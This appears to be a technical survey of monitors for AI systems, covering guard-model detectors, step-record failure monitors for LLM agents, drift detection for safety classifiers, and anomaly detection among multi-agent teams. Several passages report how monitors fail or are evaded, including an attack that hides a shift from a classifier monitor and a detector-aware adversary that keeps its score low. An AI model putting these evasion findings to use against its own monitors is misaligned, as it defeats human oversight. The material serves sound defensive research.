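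The detector in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on unfamiliarity, because it trains on no harmful examples. Its reference set is about 40,000 harmless English prompts. Three text-embedding models turn each new prompt into vectors, and the detector measures how well these fit among their nearest neighbours in the reference set. Checking a model's output every 20 tokens added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

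On one collection of offensive posts, the detector caught 95% with a false positive rate of 2.0%. These posts are easier to separate from the reference prompts because they differ in style as well as harmfulness. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two benchmarks with many prompts phrased as ordinary questions, the same version's AUROC fell to 0.61 and 0.58.

The detector's AUROC was also about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content looks similar in any language, but the harmless prompts in this test came from their own English collection, so a detector that flagged all non-English text would also score well. MOOD's Swahili result shows that a distance-based detector can easily do this.

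### Monitoring from step records

An agent can fail without writing anything a guard model would flag, for example by calling the same tool repeatedly, drifting from its task, or basing its answer on a corrupted file. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that detects such failures from a short numerical record of each step. The monitor needs neither access to the model's internals nor a second language model.

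The basic record has 43 numbers:

- 32 summarise the text of the step. A fixed hashing rule computes them from three-character sequences, so no embedding model is necessary.
- 4 describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens.
- 7 describe the action, including its type, how long it took, how long the output was and whether there was an error.

Later versions add 8 measures of behaviour, such as retries and similarity to the original task, and 9 measures of content, such as whether a tool's result matches the query and has a valid format.

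An *echo-state network* learns to predict the next record. It is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and never change. With x_t for the record at step t and h_t for the network's memory,

h_t = (1 − α) · h_(t−1) + α · tanh(W h_(t−1) + W_in x_t), and x̂_(t+1) = A [h_t; x_t; 1].

The matrices W and W_in are random, α controls how quickly the memory changes, and x̂_(t+1) is the prediction. Dubey fits only the matrix A, by least squares on healthy runs. Fitting A takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds to train all the connections of a recurrent network.

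The monitor runs a separate network and a separate CUSUM of prediction errors for each of the three groups of numbers. It raises an alarm when the highest of the three sums crosses a threshold set on other healthy runs. Keeping the groups separate prevents the 32 text numbers from masking a change in the 4 uncertainty numbers. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and producing the record typically takes another 0.7.

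Dubey collected 2,823 episodes from four language models and three agent frameworks, and deliberately introduced most of the failures. The monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the collection. It detected only 28% of episodes with corrupted content, such as a wrong document or a garbled tool result. The nine content measures raised this to 59%. (A more detailed table in the paper gives 27% and 58%.) They also raised detection of behavioural failures such as loops from 74% to 79%.

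The improvement on corrupted content came from systems where the corruption was visible in the recorded text. In some frameworks, the corruption left that text unchanged, so the new measures added nothing. If corruption changes a hotel's price from 120 to 210 euros, the record still contains a well-formed, plausible number, and Dubey notes that only an outside reference can reveal the error.

The network also has to accumulate evidence over several steps. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, it detected 40 percentage points more failures than a Mahalanobis detector that scored each step separately. When three or fewer remained, the advantage was only 9 points. Short failures therefore hurt the monitor's performance on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset. Its AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to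 give a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected only 4.8% of failures.

What counts as healthy also depended on the deployment. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools, the AUROC was 0.527, and three quarters of healthy runs caused a false alarm. Recalibrating on healthy runs from the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore has to collect new healthy runs before the monitor is useful again.

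Failures that arose naturally were harder for the monitor to detect than the introduced ones. Among 30 runs with unusually random sampling, 11 failed on their own. The monitor ranked these failures no higher than the healthy runs, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42, and caught one of three answers with made-up figures. Seven of the 11 runs had stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checked whether a run had given an answer caught all seven.

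Other simple checks also did well. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms on the same runs. In 120 later episodes, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. These checks only work when an engineer can specify in advance what a correct run must contain, which is possible for an expense report but difficult for open-ended research. For the expense report, it makes sense to write the checks first and use a statistical monitor for whatever they don't cover.

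### Shifts in what a safety classifier sees

A guard model's accuracy can fall as users and attackers change what they write. The operator may not notice for weeks because correct labels are rarely available promptly. Operators can monitor the distribution of the guard model's scores, which requires no labels.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equally large sample from the start of the stream. The comparison uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*,

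D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 5% of the reference scores and 30% of the recent scores are above 0.5, D is at least 0.25.

Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, including paraphrased harmful prompts, mixed languages and known jailbreaks. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor raised an alarm in every shifted stream, but in the other runs it did so too early or also raised one on the unshifted stream.

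With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but it varied a lot between combinations. DeBERTa, a small classifier, needed about 24 prompts to reveal the jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a much larger one, needed 94 to reveal mixed languages.

These results probably overstate how well the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the monitor would have raised an alarm even if the classifier had been working perfectly. Conversely, when Leong streamed prompts that an attacker's algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa, the monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because the attack had lowered the scores to the level of harmless text.

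False alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt normal streams, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service handling 50,000 prompts a day would have roughly 2 to 10 false alarms daily. On more varied harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%.

The sliding-window test has no formal limit on false alarms over a long deployment. Leong sets its threshold from 50 simulated normal streams, so the measured rates apply to streams of similar length and content. Leong also tried a betting test. Its guarantee depends on knowing the exact average of normal scores, as does the guarantee for Zhou and colleagues' gambler. In simulations with a nominal 5% limit, estimating that average from 500 scores raised the false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to between 1.0%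 and 4.5%.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the chance that a guard model's verdict is wrong. They train two small linear classifiers, or *probes*, on the guard model's activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. The labels come from a language model that applies the operator's written policy. If the estimated chance of error is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. In tests with three guard models and two datasets, this caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the guard model had let through.

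Applying CUSUM to the same estimates detects drift by accumulating evidence that too many verdicts look doubtful. Sandoval and Topcu left one of ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and mixed it gradually into normal traffic until it made up 30% of items. The detector raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. On their schedule, about 7,300 items had arrived by then since the mixing began, roughly 400 of them from the new category. The detector would therefore catch a sustained campaign but not the first few hundred attempts.

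It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 clean runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the guard model's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms. For detection alone, the simpler test looks better, but the operator can retrain the probes after an alarm without changing the guard model. With a limited number of new labels, retraining kept performance within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, though recall improved in only 44 of those 79.

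After each repair, the detector treats the new mixture of traffic as normal. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with five sequences of successive campaigns, and two ended with a campaign that caused no alarm. Earlier campaigns had made harmful items common in the reference traffic, so another kind of harm no longer stood out. The Swahili fix carries a similar risk because each addition makes the reference set larger and more varied.

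### Stopping an unsafe answer while it is being written

An operator may also want to stop a single bad answer before the model finishes it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the *verifier*, to estimate after each step how likely the output is to be safe. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ.

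They choose λ with labelled examples. Suppose there are n safe outputs in the calibration data and a given λ would wrongly flag k of them at some point. To keep the false alarm rate at or below ε, they use the largest λ that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 safe outputs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them. The limit applies to the whole output, however many steps it has. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it flags fewer outputs and so misses more unsafe ones.

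The operator can instead use labelled unsafe outputs to limit missed detections. This raises the false alarm rate. The labelled outputs also have to represent the failures that will occur in deployment, and none exist for failures no one has foreseen.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the single threshold with e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate estimator for each step and runs a sequential hypothesis test. On mathematics problems, e-valuator caught more wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false alarm limit in some tests.

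The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset when the verifier was trained to spot harmful text token by token, but fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of longer conversations when the verifier was Llama Guard. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions removes the need for a second model, but at a false alarm rate of about 30%, it cut the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

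These limits, like the conformal guarantees for robots, may fail once the inputs shift, so the operator needs a separate shift detector to know when to recalibrate.

It is difficult to restore a detector's guarantee after a shift without new labels. Leong tried to do this for sets of labels designed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. When the traffic changed to jailbreak prompts, the sets for Llama Guard contained the correct label only 54% of the time. The standard repair, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, raised this only to 56%. In thousands of dimensions, a simple classifier could separate the old and new activations perfectly, so no calibration example was similar enough to receive extra weight. Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions before reweighting raised the figure to 88.5%, though Leong tested this on only one kind of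 shift.

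## Detecting unfamiliar teammates, opponents and team sizes

An agent trained with one set of partners can do badly with partners that follow different policies, as when a warehouse robot has to work alongside unfamiliar robots. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two methods on cooperation with partners the agent had not met in training. Neither method improved much with experience of a new partner, even when that partner had also been trained by reinforcement learning. Such a partner is a milder change than one that follows hand-written rules.

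### Other agents as part of the dynamics

Write a_i for the action of agent i and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others. The physical world responds to all these actions together, with probability P_env(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ). From agent i's point of view, as *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) sets out, the transition probability is

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P_env(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they do it in state s.

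Suppose two robots reach a narrow gap from opposite sides. If the first drives forward and the second waits, the first gets through. If both drive forward, both get stuck. In training, the second robot waited 90% of the time, so the first robot got through on 90% of the occasions when it drove forward. A new partner that waits only 20% of the time cuts this to 20%, although the floor, the wheels and the gap are the same. Under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, the new partner is a semantic anomaly for the first robot, because it changes which states follow which actions.

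This only matters if the partner's policy changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that if the other agents don't learn, an agent faces a stable environment even when the others act at random, so single-agent methods are enough.

A dynamics model such as PEDM could in principle detect the new partner, but it has to treat the partner's choice as noise. The robots got stuck in one out of ten training encounters. PEDM scores a transition by its closest sampled prediction, so it would probably give "stuck" a low anomaly score however often it happened. Predicting what the partner will do is more direct.

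### Predicting a teammate's actions

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector with no central monitor. Each agent watches its teammates using only its own observations. For each teammate, it runs a recurrent network that outputs a probability for every action the teammate might take next. A team of ten therefore needs 90 networks. The researchers first train the team, then freeze the policies and train these networks on 20,000 episodes of normal play.

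Write p_l(a) for the predicted probability of action a at step l, and a_l for the action the teammate actually took. The score averages over the last w steps:

S_t = (1/w) Σ log( max_a p_l(a) / p_l(a_l) ).

Kazari and colleagues call the negative of this number the *normality score* and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

If the network assigns a probability of 60% to waiting, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right, then waiting adds 0 to the sum, turning left adds log 2 = 0.69 and turning right adds log 6 = 1.79. Dividing by the largest probability prevents alarms about a teammate who is merely hard to predict. For example, if five actions each have a probability of 20%, any of them adds 0.

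The tests used two team battles from the game StarCraft II, a task called Tag in which three agents chase a fourth, and a food-gathering task for five agents. In each, an adversary interfered with one agent, either by choosing that agent's actions to minimise the team's reward or by distorting the agent's observations. An attack counted as detected as soon as any teammate raised an alarm.

| AUROC | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Tag | Food gathering |
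|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary chooses the actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Adversary distorts the observations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

In the larger battle, which lasts up to 150 steps, the average detection delay was under 10 steps, with almost no false alarms. The delay rose to about 20 steps when the attack started at a random moment. Detection took up a larger share of Tag's 25-step episodes, because the first few moves are nearly random and provide little information.

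These are strong results for sabotage, but a saboteur is an easy kind of unfamiliar teammate to notice, because an agent trying to lose will often do things that a normal teammate almost never does. Kazari and colleagues did not test competent partners with different habits, and the AUROC for such partners could be much lower.

Kazari and colleagues also tested an adversary that knew about the detector and learned to do damage while keeping its detection score low. In three of the four environments, it could hide only by doing less damage. In the fourth, a food-gathering task, it did as much damage as the unrestricted adversary, and the detector caught only about 20% of its episodes. They suggest this is because agents that see different things can't predict each other well, and because some tasks need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins them.

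Averaging over a long window also delays the alarm when an attack starts late, because the earlier normal steps keep the average low. A short window avoids this but makes the score noisier. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) replaces the average with CUSUM and extends the method to continuous actions, such as motor forces.

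In this version, the network predicts a mean and a covariance matrix for the teammate's next action, and the score depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the action. If the action has d dimensions and the predicted distribution is right, the squared distance averages d in every state. CUSUM therefore has a known baseline, whereas most detectors in earlier sections had to estimate theirs.

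The detector keeps two sums, one for distances that are too large and one for distances that are too small. The second sum detects teammates that are too predictable. With four dimensions, the squared distance should average 4. A compromised robot that always took the mean action would have a distance of 0, and a detector that looked only for large distances would rate it as normal.

Against the most damaging adversary, the AUROC was at least 0.993 in all four environments, compared with 0.758 to 0.972 for the 2023 method applied to discretized versions of the same actions. In the World Comm environment, however, the AUROC was only 0.677 for a teammate that acted at random, even though it reduced the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two thirds of the damage done by the worst attack. These figures don't fully support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very little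 effect can escape detection.

The covariance matrix was essential because, as with the two wheel speeds, only the combination of action dimensions looks abnormal. When the network treated the dimensions as independent, the AUROC for detecting random actions fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag and from 0.99 to 0.73 in a walking task.

### Team sizes, known opponents and unfamiliar tasks

Three other methods could also be the basis for an alarm, but their papers do little to test them as detectors and report no false positive rate, recall or AUROC.

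*Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (Jayalath, Morad and Prorok, 2024) presents a *set autoencoder* designed to let agents share their observations in a form that works for many tasks. The encoder compresses all the agents' observations, in any order and number, into one fixed-size vector, which the agents' policies use. A decoder rebuilds the set of observations from that vector, and the reconstruction error serves as an OOD score. The threshold is the mean error during the autoencoder's training plus three standard deviations.

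In one test, the autoencoder had trained on groups of one, two and three agents in a target-finding task. Its error stayed below the threshold with three agents but rose above it with four or five. In another test, in a cooking game, the researchers replaced one agent's observations with random noise, and the error again rose above the threshold.

Both changes are easy to detect. An operator can notice a fourth agent by counting, and pure noise doesn't resemble anything in the game. The noise result is also a mean over the last ten rounds of training, while an alarm during a run would have to rely on individual steps, whose errors vary more. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, about 0.1% of normal errors exceed the threshold of three standard deviations above the mean, but for other distributions the share can be as high as 10%. The high error for larger teams was a sign of novelty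 but not of failure, since Jayalath and colleagues trained new policies for four and five agents on top of the same autoencoder, and these clearly beat policies without communication.

A different approach is to keep a list of the policies that another agent might follow and work out which one it is using. OPS-DeMo, the method of Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keeps a *running error* R for every policy on the list. If the other agent takes action a in state s, and a listed policy would have taken it with probability p(a | s), the update for that policy is

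R_t = R_(t−1) + (1 − p(a | s)) − D,

with R kept between zero and a threshold. When the error of the policy that the method currently assumes reaches the threshold, it switches to the policy with the smallest error.

The term D stops the error from growing just because the policy is random. It lies between the average error of an agent that follows the policy, e₁ = Σ p(a | s)(1 − p(a | s)), and that of an agent that picks among the n actions at random, e₀ = (n − 1)/n:

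D = α · e₁ + (1 − α) · e₀.

Suppose a policy gives four actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then e₁ = 0.48 and e₀ = 0.75, and α = 0.9 gives D = 0.507. On average, the running error R falls by 0.027 per step if the other agent follows the policy and rises by 0.243 if it acts at random. Raising α to 0.99 increases the rise slightly, to 0.267, but shrinks the fall to 0.003, so chance errors take far longer to fade. The rule also fails to detect an agent that always takes the 70% action, because its error is 0.3 at every step, which is less than D, so R stays at zero.

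Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10-by-10 grid with two predators and two prey. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and the other had to notice the switch and go after the other prey. The second predator's average reward per episode was 90 with OPS-DeMo, compared with 60 for a single policy trained against the same switching. The running errors rose quickly after each switch, and the assumed policy was correct more often when α was higher.

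This experiment tested whether OPS-DeMo could tell two known policies apart. Both were on its list, so the experiment did not test detection of unfamiliar policies, and Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen opponents to future work. If an opponent matched nothing on the list, every running error would tend to climb to the threshold, and OPS-DeMo would keep recording switches that had not happened. An operator could treat that pattern as an OOD alarm, but this use would need its own test.

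*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRAMA, a method that clusters similar training episodes into classes. Each agent then predicts from its own observations which class the current episode belongs to. In StarCraft battles with four possible combinations of units, the classes corresponded closely to the combinations.

Na and colleagues then tested the agents on new combinations of units. When a new combination shared units with familiar ones, agents often chose the closest class with high confidence, and the team won 63% of its battles, compared with 71% on familiar combinations. When every unit was of a single type, the team won 28%, and in one example the agents' predictions were weak. The researchers suggest flagging a task as highly unfamiliar when confidence falls below a threshold, such as 50%, but they did not test this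 as a detector. It would presumably share the weaknesses of softmax confidence, and it would miss the new combinations that agents confidently assigned to a familiar class.

### Monitoring agents jointly

A monitor that scores agents one at a time can miss a change in how their choices are correlated. Suppose two robots each turn left or right at every step. In training, each turned left half the time, independently of the other. After deployment, they always turn the same way, though each still turns left half the time.

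| First robot, second robot | Probability in training | Probability in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left, right | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right, right | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A monitor that sees only one of the robots gets a sequence of fair coin flips both before and after the change. More data won't help, because each robot's marginal distribution doesn't change. A joint monitor can compare the two robots' choices. In training they match half the time, so the probability of seven matches in a row is (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%. In deployment the choices always match in the first seven steps.

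The teammate-action detectors would also miss this change. The first robot's network would assign a 50% probability to each of the second robot's choices, so either choice would add 0 to the score. Kazari and colleagues point out that one agent's score doesn't depend on what the others do, which lets their detector identify two compromised agents at once. For the same reason, it misses agents that change only in how they coordinate their actions. To detect the matching, the network would also need the first robot's current choice as an input.

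The 1/128 figure applies to a single check of seven steps. A monitor that runs continuously and raises an alarm after any seven matches in a row has a 54% chance of a false alarm in a normal 200-step run. Requiring 15 matches makes false alarms about 65,000 steps apart on average and adds only eight steps of delay. Counting matches and restarting the count after a mismatch is exactly the CUSUM rule for this problem, because a single mismatch rules out the deployed behaviour. Weaker coordination takes much longer to detect. If the robots matched 60% of the time instead of always, each step would provide about 1/34 as much evidence.

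Larger groups are harder to monitor. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and each pair's monitor adds its own false alarms. Monitoring pairs can also miss patterns that involve three or more robots. Suppose two robots turn left or right at random, and a third turns left when the first two match and right otherwise. Every pair then looks independent, and only a monitor that covers all three can detect the rule. But the number of possible action combinations grows quickly with group size. Ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million, too many to estimate the full joint distribution by counting.

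Separate monitors are common in practice because different teams or companies run the agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes customer-support agents with one monitoring system each. In its example, the rate at which one group passes cases to senior agents rises to 1.3 standard deviations above normal, and its monitor raises no alarm because the threshold is 2. If four independent groups had each shown the same increase in the same week, combining their records would give a deviation of 2.6, enough for an alarm.

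Some joint monitors use game theory to define normal behaviour. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether the players in a repeated game are still at an *equilibrium*, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Like the method of Zhou and colleagues, the test uses bets, here placed against the equilibrium, and evidence of a deviation accumulates when the observed payoffs break the equilibrium's conditions. The operator doesn't have to estimate the whole joint distribution, but does have to know the payoffs.

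Designers may also want matching behaviour, in which case a loss of coordination would be the anomaly. A traffic light, for example, makes drivers safer by making their choices depend on each other. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies players who coordinate through a public signal of this kind and need to notice quickly if an adversary tampers with it. The paper's detector is a generalised form of CUSUM.

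### When partners change for good reasons

Agents that keep learning will change their behaviour even if nothing is wrong. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of two players who learn as they play rock-paper-scissors. One favours paper, so the other learns to favour scissors, so the first changes again. A detector fitted to their behaviour at any one moment would soon raise an alarm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the problem *policy drift*. While all the agents are updating, their data have no stable joint distribution, so a detector has no fixed record of normal behaviour.

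In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured how often ordinary learning sets off change detectors. In their task, a "speaker" sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a "listener", which has to move to the landmark of that colour. The two agents invent a code as they learn. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed the colours of the landmarks, so the old code might no longer work. The detectors monitored only the team's reward per episode, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent values with earlier ones.

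| Input to the test | Alarms before the change | Average delay, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.3 | 4,178 (detected in one run of three) |
| Smoothed reward | 300 | 52 |
| Variability of the smoothed reward | 8 | 262 |

The test on smoothed reward had the shortest delay, 52 episodes, but this is no evidence that it detected the change. It raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, and a detector raising alarms at random at that rate would raise its first one about 67 episodes after the change. The third version's delay of 262 episodes is more meaningful because it raised a false alarm only about once every 2,400 episodes. These figures are rough because each version had only three runs.

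Deployed agents often have frozen policies, so their behaviour doesn't drift constantly, but they are still updated occasionally. If each robot in a team of ten has a predictor for every teammate, retraining one robot makes nine predictors out of date. The operator can expect alarms after a planned update and recalibrate once someone has checked that the new behaviour is safe. An alarm with no update on record deserves more attention.

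A change that is harmless when all agents make it can be dangerous when only some do. Suppose all the robots in a warehouse trained to keep left when they pass each other, and an update makes them all keep right. The teammate predictors raise alarms at every meeting, although the robots pass as safely as before. If the update reaches only half the fleet, the predictors raise the same kind of alarm, but now some robots meet head-on. A joint monitor that checks whether two robots keep to the same side would raise an alarm only in the second case. To build it, an engineer would have to know in advance that this relation matters.

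## How detectors are tested

Researchers have tested the detectors described so far in very different ways, so an AUROC of 0.95 in one paper may be a weaker result than 0.85 in another. The faults differ in size, the thresholds are set by different rules, and in some tests a detector can raise its score by picking up signals unrelated to the fault.

### The steps of a sound test

1. Freeze the policy and record normal episodes, then divide them into separate sets. In their work on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues recorded 30 episodes for fitting, 20 for learning how scores normally change during an episode, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing.
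2. Fit the detector, using normal episodes only.
3. Set the threshold on normal episodes that played no part in the fitting.
4. Choose the faults and their sizes before looking at any detector's scores.
5. Start each fault at a known step. Run the same episode again without the fault, from the same random seed, for comparison.
6. Report the AUROC, the false positive rate on unused normal episodes, and the detection delay.

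The number of normal runs limits how low a false alarm rate the threshold can target. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of runs. The threshold then has to be the highest score from those 19 runs, because a new normal run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. A target of 1% would take 99 runs. Checking the false alarm rate also takes many runs. The same paper counted false alarms on 20 further successful runs per task, but a detector that raises false alarms in 14% of runs still has about a 5% chance of raising none in 20.

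The threshold can also change during a run. Römer and colleagues found that their uncertainty scores vary considerably within each run and are often lowest at the start. A simple approach is to set the threshold at each step to the 95th percentile of normal scores for that step, but their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this, because the risk of a false alarm accumulates from step to step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses the threshold ζ_t = μ_t + b_t, where μ_t is the mean normal score at step t and b_t is a margin wide enough that at most a chosen share of normal runs ever cross the threshold.

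Choosing the size of a fault is hard because a higher setting doesn't always alter the data more. Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault altered the data at a range of settings, without running any detector, and used the results to define five levels. They excluded faults whose effect shrank as the setting rose. This happened with delayed observations in four of six environments. It may be because some movements repeat. If a walking robot's readings arrive exactly one stride late, they look almost the same as the current ones.

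### Why action faults have to be live

Suppose the warehouse robot's steering jams to the left at step 100. The robot leaves the aisle, and its policy then faces situations it would not otherwise have met. A tester who has only a recording of a normal run could change the recorded actions to "left", but the recorded states would still show the robot driving down the aisle. A detector that scores transitions would catch this fault too easily, because every movement contradicts the recorded action, while a detector that uses only states could not catch it at all, because the states haven't changed. The edited actions are also wrong, since a real jammed robot's policy would keep issuing its own commands.

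*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag et al.) injects action and dynamics faults into the simulator while it runs. The detectors receive the action the policy commanded, not the one the simulator carried out.

Researchers can simulate sensor faults by editing recordings. This lets them compare the same run with and without the fault, but it is fully realistic only if the fault affects the monitor's copy of the data and not the policy's. Grease on a camera lens, for example, would also change how the policy steers, and an edited recording doesn't include the effects of that change.

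Language-model agents also need live tests, because a failed tool call changes what the agent does next. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected faults into five running systems and paired each of 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run on the same input. But the paired runs did not match perfectly, even apart from the fault. One fault delayed messages between agents by 15 seconds, yet the measured time changed by −3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's own work also varied. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in whether a later tool call exposed the error to the agent.

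### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released by Mittag and colleagues in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine faults in the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander. At each step, the agent observes eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines (left, main or right) or none. All episodes use the same trained policy, which has mastered the task. The detectors learn from 30 normal episodes and are then tested on 20 episodes per fault. Each test episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it.

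Six of the detectors use methods from earlier sections: PEDM, ensemble disagreement, an autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance, CUSUM and a density model. The density model is a *kernel density estimate*, which gives high density to points close to many normal states. The *time-series features* detector summarises a sliding window of recent readings, for example by their means and slopes, and compares the summary with those of normal windows. *Lyapunov divergence* measures how quickly the current trajectory moves away from the most similar normal one.

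| Fault | How the testers inject it | What happens | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Edited recording | Every reading gets random noise | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Correlation break | Edited recording | Some sensors' readings are shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Feature dropout | Edited recording | Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 |
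| Regime switch | Edited recording | All readings shift and become more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Dynamics scaling | Live | Every change of state is larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | The lander often repeats an earlier engine action | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Live | Changes of state grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Observation delay | Edited recording | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
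| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live | Changes of state are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading, only late.

The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may come partly from the labels. The benchmark counts every step after the onset as abnormal, including steps when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the engine fired on 30% of steps and the other steps looked normal, a detector that recognised every altered step would have an AUROC of only 0.65.

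The kernel density estimate did best on the stuck actuator because the fault soon takes the lander to unusual places. It detects the lander's unusual position rather than the jam, so an engineer could not tell from the alarm what had broken.

Detection depends as much on the size of the fault as on its type. PEDM's AUROC for dynamics scaling was 0.608 when each change of state was 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when it was 120% larger.

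| Detector | Mean AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Average steps to the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
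| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

These are averages over the nine faults, with each miss counted as 334 steps. The false positive rate is per step. Even for PEDM, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the steps after a fault would also flag 38% of normal steps.

### Scores that drift without a fault

A detector's score can rise during a normal episode. Suppose the detector usually gives the warehouse robot scores of 1, 2 and 3 in the open hall, then 4, 5 and 6 near the shelves, where the robot's movements are harder to predict. A tester introduces a fault that has no effect halfway through the episode, as the robot reaches the shelves. Comparing the scores after the fault with those before it gives an AUROC of 1, as if detection were perfect. Comparing them with the scores at the same steps of a fault-free run, which are also 4, 5 and 6, gives 0.5, which is chance level.

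Mittag and colleagues call the second method *matched-time* comparison, and the AUROCs in both tables use it. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 in the raw before-and-after comparison but 0.539 in the matched one, barely better than guessing. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Starting the fault at a random step would not fix the raw comparison. A detector that only outputs the step number would still have a raw AUROC of 1, because the steps after a fault are always later than the ones before it.

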